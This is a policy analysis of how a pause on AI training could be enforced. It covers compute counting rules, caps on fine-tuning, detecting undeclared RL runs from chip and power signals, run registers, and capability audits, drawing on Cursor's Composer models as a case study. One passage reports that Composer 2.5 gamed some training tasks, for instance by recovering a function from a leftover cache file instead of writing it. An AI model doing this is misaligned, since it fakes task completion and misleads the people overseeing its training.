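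1. Count all computing on AI chips that generates, scores or learns from model outputs, if it contributes to a change in a model's weights by any method. This brings in rollouts, and it covers evolution strategies along with any later technique that avoids backward passes.
2. For every model involved, count 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it processes and 6 for each token used in an update. Add the cost of attention when the text is long. Tokens that a model reads again count again, unless the system has stored the earlier calculation. With a fixed formula, two developers with the same run get the same total.
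3. Include judges, reward models and reference copies, wherever they run and whoever owns them. A developer could otherwise move grading to another company's service and subtract it. If the developer cannot find out how large a judge is, the rule should treat it as equal in size to the model in training, or larger if the judge is clearly a stronger model.
4. Include discarded rollouts. Include text that a model originally wrote for customers as well, from the moment the developer trains on it. Otherwise the cheapest way to get uncounted rollouts would be to collect them from the product.
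5. Add together all attempts that start from the same version of a model, including failed and abandoned ones, and carry the total forward through every later update. This stops a developer from launching ten runs and declaring one. It is harsh on a developer whose machines crash, but a slightly higher cap deals with that more simply than an exemption, which would require an inspector to judge whether each failure was genuine.
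6. Treat an enlarged model as a continuation of the original and keep its total. Adding parameters then gives no fresh allowance.
7. Require a second count from chips, hours and peak speed. Dividing the first count by the hardware's peak gives the utilisation that the developer is implicitly claiming. Suppose it reports 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP for a run that occupied 1,000 of the chips Thomson Reuters used for 30 days. Their peak over that time is 5.8 × 10^24, so the claim implies a utilisation of 1%, and the inspector should ask what else the chips were doing. A low figure is grounds for questions and not proof of a breach, since *RSIMed* suggests that ordinary RL can run at 4% or less. A developer that has kept no token records should have its hardware counted at full peak speed, which makes record-keeping the cheaper option.
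8. Log the hours of the processors that host environments, without converting them to FLOP. Their arithmetic is negligible, but the hours give inspectors separate evidence of how much practice took place.
9. Keep the token counts, chip logs and saved versions of the model for inspection throughout the pause. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Until one exists, an inspector needs the original records to repeat the calculation.

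## Setting a limit on permitted fine-tuning

Even if every developer counts compute the same way, drafters still have to decide how much fine-tuning to allow. The limit could be a fixed number of FLOP, a share of the compute used to train the base model, a maximum gain in capability, a list of permitted purposes, or a requirement that a minimum share of the company's computing serve outside customers. Most fine-tuning uses so little compute that any sensible compute limit would permit it, so the difficult choices concern a few companies that use a great deal of compute to further train other developers' models.

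### How much room ordinary work needs

A clinic that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of its own records would use about 5 × 10^17 FLOP (6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^7). It could do this about 200,000 times before reaching MIRI's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP.

| Run | FLOP | Share of a 10^23 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 5 × 10^17 | 0.0005% |
| Microsoft's RL for Phi-4-reasoning | 4 × 10^19 | 0.04% |
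| 100 billion active parameters, 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 | 0.06% |
| Thomson Reuters' continued pretraining, by the token formula | 2 × 10^22 | 20% |
| Nvidia's RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 1.5 × 10^23 | 150% |
| DeepSeek's RL for R1 | 6 × 10^23 | 600% |

Thomson Reuters trained on 200 billion tokens, far more text than most companies own, and that stage of training used only a fifth of the 10^23 FLOP cap. A cap of 10^22 FLOP would not affect a customer that fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

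### What each kind of limit does

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through | When inspectors can check | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute cap | Long RL runs and continued pretraining | Short runs on well-chosen data | Before and during the run | Product companies if the cap is too low, the public if it is too high |
| Share of the base model's compute | Runs that are large for their base model | Very large runs on the largest models | Before and during, if they know the base model's compute | Outside modifiers, who may not know that figure |
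| Capability cap | Gains above an allowance | Gains that the tests miss | At intervals during the run, and after it | The developer if a test reads too high, the public if it reads too low |
| Permitted purposes | Work that a developer admits is general | General gains from work with a product label | Before, from the application, and after, from records | The developer if doubtful cases count as banned, otherwise the public |
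| Floor for outside customers | No particular run, but it slows all of them | Any run that fits in the remaining compute | Continuously | The company and its researchers if the floor is too high, the public if it is too low |

The fixed cap and the share differ most for large models. For supervised fine-tuning, the share is a ratio of tokens, because the model's size cancels out of the fine-tuning and pretraining compute. If a developer pretrained a model on 10 trillion tokens, a 1% limit allows 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning, whether the model has 8 billion parameters or 800 billion. RL takes about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6, so the same limit allows 60 billion tokens, or 6 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens. Ord estimates that turning the first base models into reasoning models took about 1% extra compute.

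If the limit were a share of the original model's training compute, a share small enough to prevent a large fine-tuning run on a frontier model would also inconvenience people working on smaller models. A 0.1% limit would allow 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning on a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but only 10^20 FLOP on one trained with 10^23. A fixed cap avoids this problem, and inspectors can apply it without knowing how much compute was used to train the original model.

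### Cursor and the large product run

The models of Cursor, which sells a programming tool, are a hard case for all of these limits. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor first continued pretraining it on a large body of text, mostly code, then ran large-scale RL on programming tasks in environments that copied real sessions in its product. Moonshot called this "high-compute RL training" in a statement that Willison reproduces.

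The training made a large difference. On CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from Cursor's own programming work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A company that had not pretrained its own base model had therefore come close to the frontier in one valuable skill. CursorBench is the company's own benchmark, but the score also rose from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work.

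Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor built on the same version of Kimi K2.5, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The new model scored 69.3 on Terminal-Bench. Cursor states in its product material that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into "additional training and RL". If the remaining 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot (85 ÷ 15). That would be 17 times the one-third threshold at which the EU begins to treat a modifier as a provider.

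The same percentage gives a rough estimate of how much compute Cursor used. For Cursor's training to stay under MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP, Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K2.5 with less than 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is enough for only about 90 billion tokens with 32 billion active parameters. Thomson Reuters used more than twice as many tokens to adapt a model to professional work. If Moonshot used 10 trillion tokens, Cursor's training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the cap. Cursor may have counted compute differently from the rule in the previous section, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

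A compute cap would therefore stop a run like Cursor's. Inspectors could also detect such a run in advance, but they would have to look in several places. Cursor used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four for the Composer 2 run, and another company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. An inspector who visited only Cursor's training cluster would have missed all the rollout generation. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on training requires an account of all the company's compute, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

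It is harder to decide whether the pause should stop Cursor. Exempting product companies would now exempt a team inside a frontier developer, although a drafter might have wanted to spare Cursor when it had no frontier model of its own. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company. SpaceX's AI division had already released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026). Other frontier developers could buy or create a similar team to qualify for the exemption.

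### Small training sets with large effects

Compute caps can also be too permissive, because some very small runs make models much better. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the initial training. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while the fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

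That review came before reasoning models and included no new experiments. It also covered prompting methods and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work), which a limit on training cannot restrict. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepted that fine-tuning could make a model much more capable but still recommended that regulators count only the large pretraining run.

Two papers from early 2025 made that advice look risky. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from about 27% to 50%, and rose further when the researchers made it reason for longer. Even with the chips at full speed, the run would have used at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, so a developer could do 4,000 such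 runs under MIRI's cap. *LIMO*, by Ye and colleagues, reported similarly large gains from 817 examples.

These results overstate what a frontier developer could gain from the same amount of fine-tuning. The 26 minutes reported in *s1* do not include training the stronger Google model that produced its worked reasoning. The model that *s1* fine-tuned also had no earlier training in long reasoning, which today's best models have already had. A thousand more examples would probably do little to improve those models' mathematics, though they might greatly improve a skill that their developers had neglected.

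More recent evidence shows that the same amount of RL compute can produce different results. Cursor took a smaller model, gave copies of it three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, and then gave each copy an identical RL run. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining earned higher rewards after RL. These runs would have counted equally towards a limit on RL alone. For Composer 2.5, Cursor also changed how the model learned from its mistakes. When a rollout contained a specific error, such as a call to a tool that didn't exist, the training software inserted a short hint at that point and trained the model towards what it would have written with the hint. Ord's calculation of at most one bit per rollout assumed a single grade at the end, but this method also provides information at individual steps.

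Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* concludes that stages of training differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, with reasoning training as its main example. There is therefore no single exchange rate between FLOP and capability, and any cap will be wrong for some runs. MIRI would reduce the drift over time with a whitelist, under which inspectors would allow monitored runs to use algorithms that existed before the treaty and treat later ones as violations. This would rule out the next version of Cursor's hints, but it requires inspectors who can recognise a new algorithm in someone else's code, and it would not address better data of a familiar kind.

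### A list of permitted purposes

A limit could be based on the purpose of the training instead of its size. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, divide a company's work into capabilities activities, which a pacing rule would restrict, and exempt activities, which include "narrow product development". They want a definition that slows progress when companies restrict the listed work, is hard to evade by relabeling that work, and is applied the same way by reasonable experts in most cases. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities activities than exempt work that speeds up progress.

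That preference puts the burden on developers, which is right for a frontier laboratory but hard on a small firm with an unusual product. The paper reduces the harm by treating work that needs little computing as negligible. The clinic would then not have to argue about its purpose, but the fine-tuning in *s1* would also count as negligible.

Cursor could make a good case that its work is narrow, since Composer models specialise entirely in programming. But programming is also what AI companies most want to automate in their own research, and a model that programs better may speed up every other part of AI development, whatever it is sold for. As a side effect of its training, Composer 2.5 also learned to get around some of its tasks instead of solving them. In one case, it reverse-engineered a leftover cache file to recover a function it was supposed to write again. Cursor found these tricks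 with monitoring tools, but an inspector would not have known from a product label to look for them.

IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes incentives instead of permission. If automated AI research passed a risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources into serving models and developing new applications. This avoids judging each run, but "new applications" again covers Cursor's business. Westover and Sheffield accept that their boundary is fuzzy and suggest dropping the product exemption if it proves too hard to apply. For a training pause, it seems better to start without the exemption. A developer's stated purpose can justify a licence for a particular run, with an inspector present, but purposes are too easy to claim to be the basis for a general exemption.

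### A cap on capability gains

A capability cap directly limits gains in capability, which is what the pause is meant to do. The developer may fine-tune a model in any way, as long as the result scores no more than a set amount above the reference checkpoint, the stored version from before the pause. A later section covers how to measure the difference, but the size of the allowance can be worked out from existing trends.

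Open-weight models improve by about 6.9 index points a year when their base models get no better at predicting text. At that rate, an allowance of 2 points lasts about three and a half months. The ends of Ivanov's confidence interval give a range of 2.7 to 5 months. A developer improving at the average rate would gain only 0.8 points in a six-week pause, well under the limit. In a year-long pause, it would use up the allowance within four months and could then make only changes that left the score unchanged.

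The regulator would come under pressure to renew the allowance at that point. If it granted another 2 points every three and a half months, the cap would permit the same progress as no cap at all. For the same reason, the developer has to measure every new version against the original checkpoint, not the previous version. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) cites a past correspondence between 5 index points and a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete. By that conversion, an early 2-point step lengthens the tasks by only about 32%, while a full year at 6.9 points makes them 2.6 times as long.

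MIRI objects to capability thresholds because the result is known only after training. This objection is strongest for a large pretraining run, which starts with no model. Fine-tuning starts with a model that inspectors have already tested and proceeds in small steps. Cursor tested versions of Composer 2 during the RL run by sending the current weights to a separate cluster and running the model there through the same software that customers use. An inspector could test a model this way at fixed intervals and stop the run when the allowance was used up. The model could still make a large gain between two tests. Shorter intervals make that less likely but require more testing.

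A mistaken starting score is harder to correct. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of repairing software in several programming languages, Cursor measured Kimi K2.5 at 65.1 using its own software, but Moonshot had reported 73.0. Composer 2, which Cursor trained from Kimi K2.5, scored 73.7. Cursor's training therefore added either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which starting score is right. A developer might ordinarily prefer the lower starting score, but under a capability cap it would prefer the higher one.

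The right allowance also depends on the purpose of the pause. MIRI distinguishes between preventing superintelligence and preventing any advance beyond current models, a goal that someone worried about jobs might have. An allowance above zero makes sense only for the first goal, and only if the current frontier is still some distance from the danger. Nobody knows how far away the danger is, so the allowance should be small.

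### A floor for outside customers

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that supports a perplexity limit, has also suggested a limit on the whole company. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on external inference, which means answering outside customers. This requirement needs little preparation, because auditors only have to check whether the company is doing anything else. The group regards it as a stopgap, and it stops every kind of fine-tuning at the company, including repairs to products.

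The next step would be to reserve at least perhaps 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, leaving 5% for everything else. The group would have third-party auditors check the allocation, and would adjust the shares after measuring how fast models were improving.

An auditor can check a floor every week without judging what a run is for or how good the result is. But the 5% of chips left over can still provide a lot of computing power. Cursor expects to train its next model on SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has computing power equivalent to a million H100 chips. 5% of that could repeat the whole of DeepSeek-R1's RL run in about 17 hours at 20% utilisation, or three days at 5% utilisation. If the company doubled its chips, the remaining 5% would double too. The floor slows a company compared with its own plans and would take up most of the chips that now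 run experiments, but it does not keep any particular model from improving.

By November, the group had replaced its floor on compute for customers with a cap on compute for capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of 15%. In their example, a company uses 19% of its compute for customers and 64% for capabilities research. Under a cap slightly looser than 15%, those shares become 51% and 19%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. The cap has one practical advantage over the 70% floor, which is that a company with too few customers can leave chips idle or do safety work instead of having to find buyers. To meet the floor, the company in the example would have to serve nearly four times as much, presumably at much lower prices.

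Some companies might not mind. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to inference. Leicht also warns that limits on inputs are fairly easy to game. The costs for others would include:

- **Lost delay where it matters.** Lifland and colleagues say that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time at lower capability levels, while they would prefer to slow down later, when the risk is greater.
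- **Less room to fund safety work.** Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can take extra safety compute from customers or from research. In the baseline case, taking it from customers early on cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, within a point of the best rule tested. A high floor for customers could rule that out. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, so the comparison is more useful than the numbers.
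- **A smaller lead over China.** Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would catch up about a year after an American halt. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks pacing may cost the United States little or no speed, because it has about nine times as much AI compute.
- **Deep access for auditors.** Even then the figures would be uncertain. Dean and Larsen's web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) puts the error at about 6% with extra safeguards. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% for research could be using 21%.

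The floor also makes no sense for organisations that have no outside customers to run inference for, such as a hospital with a few chips of its own or a startup before its first sale. A pause could apply the floor only to frontier developers, to slow their research in general, but it would still need a limit on individual models.

### A compute ceiling with a capability check

A compute ceiling stops runs like Cursor's before they begin but misses *s1*. A capability check can catch a small run with a large effect, but only after training has started. Each makes up for much of the other's weakness, so a drafter could combine them as follows.

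1. The developer may use up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training on each reference checkpoint, counted cumulatively for the whole pause. It declares each run above 10^22 FLOP in advance.
2. Models at least 25 index points below the best reference checkpoint need no capability check. OpenAI's post-training took GPT-4o up 22 points to o3, on Anthropic's version of the index, so even a gain of that size would leave such a model behind the frontier. This exempts the clinic and nearly all users of small open-weight models.
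3. For any other model, an inspector runs the tests after every 10^22 FLOP of training and again before anyone uses the new version. The allowance is 2 points above the reference checkpoint, with separate and stricter limits for dangerous skills such as breaking into computers and automating AI research.
4. If a version exceeds an allowance, the developer stops, locks that version away and returns to the last one that passed. The compute it spent still counts.

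Suppose an insurer's supplier fine-tunes a frontier model to process claims and plans to use 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The model's index score is 0.4 points above the reference after 10^22 FLOP, 1.1 points above after 2 × 10^22 and 2.3 points above after 3 × 10^22. The last score exceeds the 2-point limit, so the supplier has to go back to the second version and loses the last third of its training. It has 0.9 points and 7 × 10^22 FLOP left for the rest of the pause. A frontier developer would bear the same loss, and both would learn to stop early or to choose data that teaches the task and little else.

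In a short pause, the ceiling would be the main constraint, because few developers would gain 2 points in six weeks. In a long pause, any developer that kept finding better data and methods would use up the allowance first. A regulator could lower the ceiling as methods improved, but raising the allowance would defeat the purpose.

The combined rule has several gaps. A run like *s1* uses at most one four-hundredth of the compute between two scheduled tests, so inspectors would find a sudden gain only in the final test before use, when the model already existed. A developer could stay within 2 points on a broad index while improving greatly at something the separate limits didn't cover. Better prompts and scaffolding would still make an unchanged model more capable. Someone with a downloaded model and a few rented chips might never declare a run.

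Cursor would have to stop training successors to Composer 2.5, though it could keep selling the model. A drafter who finds that too harsh could license larger runs for companies behind the frontier, up to the level of the best reference checkpoint in each skill. This would let weaker competitors catch up without advancing the frontier, and customers would get cheaper models. It would also increase the number of companies with frontier programming abilities, and each would need a frontier developer's security. Since SpaceX now owns Cursor, the licensor would have to consider SpaceX's best model as well as Cursor's. The licence would also have to forbid using the finished model, its environments or its rollouts to train SpaceX's other models.

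## Telling reinforcement learning apart from serving customers

A compute ceiling works only if developers declare their RL runs. An auditor would have trouble finding undeclared runs by monitoring the chips, because generating text takes up most of an RL run and is also what a chat service does.

Estimates of the share of running time spent on rollouts vary with the task. Gholipour and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at length. *BatchGen* (2026) gives 60% to 80%, and *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports over 70% on tasks where the model acts over several turns. Gholipour and colleagues took their prompt and answer lengths from a week of real traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so anyone who saw only those lengths would probably have mistaken the run for a commercial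 service.

The two kinds of work can also share machines. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one system that generates text for both customers and RL. Gao and colleagues ran rollouts on chips that were also serving customers, because those chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average in a test with recorded traffic. These are ordinary ways to save money, and an auditor should expect to find them at honest companies.

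### Where the text goes

Reinforcement learning uses the text a model generates to update the model's weights, while ordinary service sends the text to a customer and leaves the weights unchanged.

| | Customer service | RL run | Where an auditor could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination of the text | Leaves for a customer | Goes to the training machines | Network records, but its later use needs software access |
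| Grading | Filters may check some answers | Rollouts get scores that guide the update | Job records for test programs; a judge model needs software access |
| Gradients | None | Computed for each update | Power, on the chips that train |
| New weights | Occasional product updates | Sent back after updates, throughout the run | Network records and the generating machines' logs |

Most of these signs are ambiguous on their own. A company that tests its own model generates and grades text without changing any weights. Supervised fine-tuning computes gradients but needs no rollouts. An overnight job that summarises a customer's documents may look like RL generation, since nobody is waiting for the answers.

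The most useful sign of reinforcement learning is that new weights keep being sent to the generating machines. *RollArt* (2025) describes how these machines stop taking new requests, load the latest weights, resume, and redo the stored calculations for half-finished rollouts. Each step can leave a log entry. A service that loads new weights a hundred times a day is almost certainly doing more than answering customers. The auditor should count the transfers rather than rely on their size, because *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cuts the traffic by a factor of up to about 100 by sending only the weights that have changed.

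How clearly the reinforcement learning loop shows up in power data depends on how the work is divided among the chips. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) compares three layouts. In the first, the same chips generate text and train in turn, so they alternate between work that is often limited by memory speed and work that uses more parallel computation. In the second, separate groups of chips generate and train, and each group waits while the other works. In the third, both groups work at once. The generating group then writes text almost without a break, and its power use may look much like that of chips serving many customers. In that case the auditor has to find the group that trains, which may be in another company's data centre, as it was for Cursor.

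### What the detectors have and haven't tested

Researchers have built several detectors that recognise training from physical signals. None of the studies below tested its detector on an RL run.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 87% against the hardest disguises it had not seen before. The operator's own software handles the readings, so the method also needs hardware that prevents tampering.

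In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their training recordings covered three kinds of fine-tuning. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the software updated the weights. When training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect, the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, but a rule based specifically on the dip raised it to at least 98%.

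RL changes the weights in the same way, so both detectors would probably recognise the chips that train. They would probably also correctly label the chips that generate rollouts as inference. But a small fine-tuning run beside a large chat service could produce the same labels as an RL run that uses the chat service's chips for rollouts instead. In the RL run, the generation counts towards the compute cap.

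False alarms also add up in a large fleet. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the cases that involved no training. At that rate, about 300 of 10,000 chips that only serve customers would be wrongly flagged at any moment. Watching each chip for longer would remove some of these false alarms, but not the ones that unusual legitimate work keeps causing.

Kimpson's detector, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), fits better with a register because it learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI programs also set off the detector, as did processing customers' prompts when Kimpson left that out of the reference recordings.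 Like an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, an alarm is a reason to investigate and does not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to witness the reference recordings and test the detector with known training, because a faulty reference can stop it from raising alarms. Kimpson used only one chip and a very small model. Rollouts that resemble declared service might not raise an alarm.

A meter on a building's power supply is easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a method that, in simulations, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method looks for power use that rises and falls about once a second as many chips calculate together and then exchange results. The simulated run took 90% of the site's AI power, whereas the chips that update weights in an RL run might be only 1% of a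 large fleet, so their rhythm could be harder to detect. Fine-tuning that the pause permits can also produce the same rhythm.

Power readings are even less useful for measuring how much RL took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that a power record alone might not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure falls to 5.9% if inspectors can re-run the declared work and the tightest conditions considered apply. For a company with 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, 5.9% of capacity over 30 days is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15 times a post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP.

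These methods may also get weaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge.

### What a run register should record

An auditor can use chip signals to decide where to look, but has to get the amounts of compute from records. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include reports of compute use and three include re-running declared work. Computing clusters already keep some of the necessary data. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a program that collects job records for every user of a cluster, but about 8% of the jobs lacked the detailed statistics that auditors would need under a pause.

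The register should have an entry for every run that changes a model's weights. Chip time spent serving customers, testing or sitting idle also needs entries, though simpler ones, so that the register covers every chip-hour. Here is an invented entry for an RL run on a model with 100 billion active parameters, using the same type of chip as above.

| Field | Example entry | What the auditor compares it with |
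|---|---|---|
| Purpose | RL for processing insurance claims | The tasks and any licence |
| Starting and final weights | A digital fingerprint of each file | Stored versions of the model |
| Tokens | 150 billion generated, 75 billion of them used in updates | Generation and training logs |
| Graders | Test programs, and a judge with 40 billion active parameters that read every token | The graders' own logs |
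| Chips | 240 generating, 100 updating weights, 30 judging | Serial numbers and locations |
| Hours | 624 | Job records and power |
| Weight transfers | 3,000 | Network records |
| Compute | 8.7 × 10^22 FLOP | A recalculation from the token counts |

An auditor can check the fields against one another. If inspectors have measured one million generated tokens per chip-hour, 240 chips would generate about 150 billion tokens in 624 hours, which matches the entry. The compute is about 10% of what all 370 chips could have done at peak speed, which is plausible for RL. If the company had declared half as many tokens for the same chips and hours, the auditor would want to know why generation was so slow.

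"Post-training" would be too vague an entry because the computing it involves can vary widely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 7,128 chip-hours for the instruction-following version and 96,561 for the reasoning version. The reasoning version used 17 times as much energy, mainly because of RL generation.

The register also needs token counts because an hour of chip time can't always be assigned to a single use. *ModelLess* (2026) lends chips to rollouts or other batch work but loads only one model at a time, so each hour can be assigned to one use. In Gao and colleagues' system, a chip holds the customers' model and the RL model together, so the same hour counts toward both.

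### Reconciling a month of records

Suppose this company's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 720-hour month. The register lists 0.4 million for training (including the run above), 0.6 million for tests and experiments, and 0.7 million for chips that were switched off or under repair. The company declares the other 5.5 million as service. The auditor checks that figure by converting token counts into chip-hours at the measured speed of one million tokens per chip-hour.

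| Use of the service chips | Generated tokens | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 3.0 trillion | 3.0 million | Bills and payments |
| Free users | 0.9 trillion | 0.9 million | Usage totals |
| The company's own staff | 0.5 trillion | 0.5 million | Internal accounts |
| Waiting for traffic | None | 0.5 million | Power and job records |
| Unexplained | Unknown | 0.6 million | None |
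| Total declared as service | | 5.5 million | |

The unexplained hours are only 8% of the company's total, but they are enough to generate 600 billion tokens. With this model, that would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the cap even without counting grading or updates.

The estimate is sensitive to the measured speed. If the true speed is 10% lower, the gap shrinks to 100 billion tokens (2 × 10^22 FLOP), and if it is 10% higher, the gap grows to 1.1 trillion tokens (2.2 × 10^23 FLOP). Inspectors should therefore measure speed separately for each model and type of chip, using prompts and answers of realistic length. Even then, they can't establish a breach of such a small cap from a company-wide total.

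The auditor should next sort the gap by machine and hour. Suppose most of it comes from 800 chips that sent little text outside the company and loaded new weights a hundred times a day. That points strongly to RL, and the auditor should ask for the job logs and saved weights. If the same chips never loaded new weights, a misfiled test is more likely.

Billing records can also fail to reveal reinforcement learning when a developer buys rollouts from a supplier. When Fireworks AI generated rollouts for Cursor, its accounts presumably showed ordinary sales to a customer. The developer's register should therefore name its suppliers, and a supplier should report any customer that keeps sending it new weights. These disclosures matter even more under a floor on outside inference, because rollouts recorded as service to customers would help a company meet it.

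### Trade secrets and customer privacy

Companies have good reasons to dislike such a register. A rival who saw its entries could learn which skills a company is training, how it grades them and how efficiently its systems run. Billing records reveal who the customers are. *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Physical sensors carry risks too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the designs and weights of neural networks from physical signals.

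However, the reconciliation above needs only totals by model, machine and hour, not customers' names or conversations. Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no weights or training data. *OmniPilot* replaces users' names with codes, although an auditor might still recognise a very large customer from its volume of use. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the detail of their recordings 256-fold, so an auditor's probe could collect much less data than theirs did. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes techniques that could let customers prove particular facts about their computing without handing over code or data.

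Totals are enough for monitoring service to customers, as long as inspectors can check them against payments, network traffic and power, but they aren't enough for monitoring training. Inspectors can't tell from a total whether the declared purpose is true, or whether a company later trained on text it first generated for customers. For runs that change weights, inspectors need to see the code, data and graders, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already requires.

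The trade-secret objection still has some force, especially if the inspectors come from a rival country. A drafter could require the company to keep the detailed records on its premises and let inspectors re-run a random sample of updates there. The inspectors would leave with the compute total and whether each sampled update matched the records, but no copy of the code or data.

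## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Under a capability cap, a developer may keep fine-tuning a model as long as the new version is not much better than the reference checkpoint. In the earlier example, the insurer's supplier had to give up a version that was 2.3 points above the reference because the limit was 2. A test of ordinary size cannot reliably distinguish a 2.3-point gain from a 2-point gain, so an inspector needs a careful procedure and a rule for doubtful results.

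### The audit step by step

1. On the first day of the pause, the developer gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and stores a copy that nobody can alter. It also stores the software, instructions and tools that it normally uses with the model. The inspector will need to run the reference again at every later test.
2. People who do not work for the developer write a private set of tasks. Most of them should be tasks that the reference solves on some attempts and fails on others, because a task it always solves can't reveal an improvement.
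3. Both versions get the same tools, the same time and the same number of tokens for each task. Testing at several budgets, such as 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens, shows whether fine-tuning has taught the model to make better use of long reasoning.
4. The inspector puts equal effort into elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out the most each version can do. Identical prompts would be unfair if the new version had learned to call its tools in a different format. The inspector could instead try 20 prompts on each version with practice tasks, then use the best one for each in the real test.
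5. The inspector compares the two versions task by task and calculates the difference, with its margin of error.
6. A rule that the regulator wrote before the test turns the result into a decision.

Companies do not usually make commitments as strict as the last step requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says the company can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, so it relies on analysis and argument instead. In a pause, that approach would let a developer see its score before arguing about what the score meant.

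### How small a difference a test can detect

Suppose the inspector gives each version its own sample of 1,000 similar tasks, and the reference solves about 60% of them. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.55 percentage points. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.55 × √2, or 2.2 points. Two equally capable versions will therefore differ by up to about 4 points in 95% of such comparisons.

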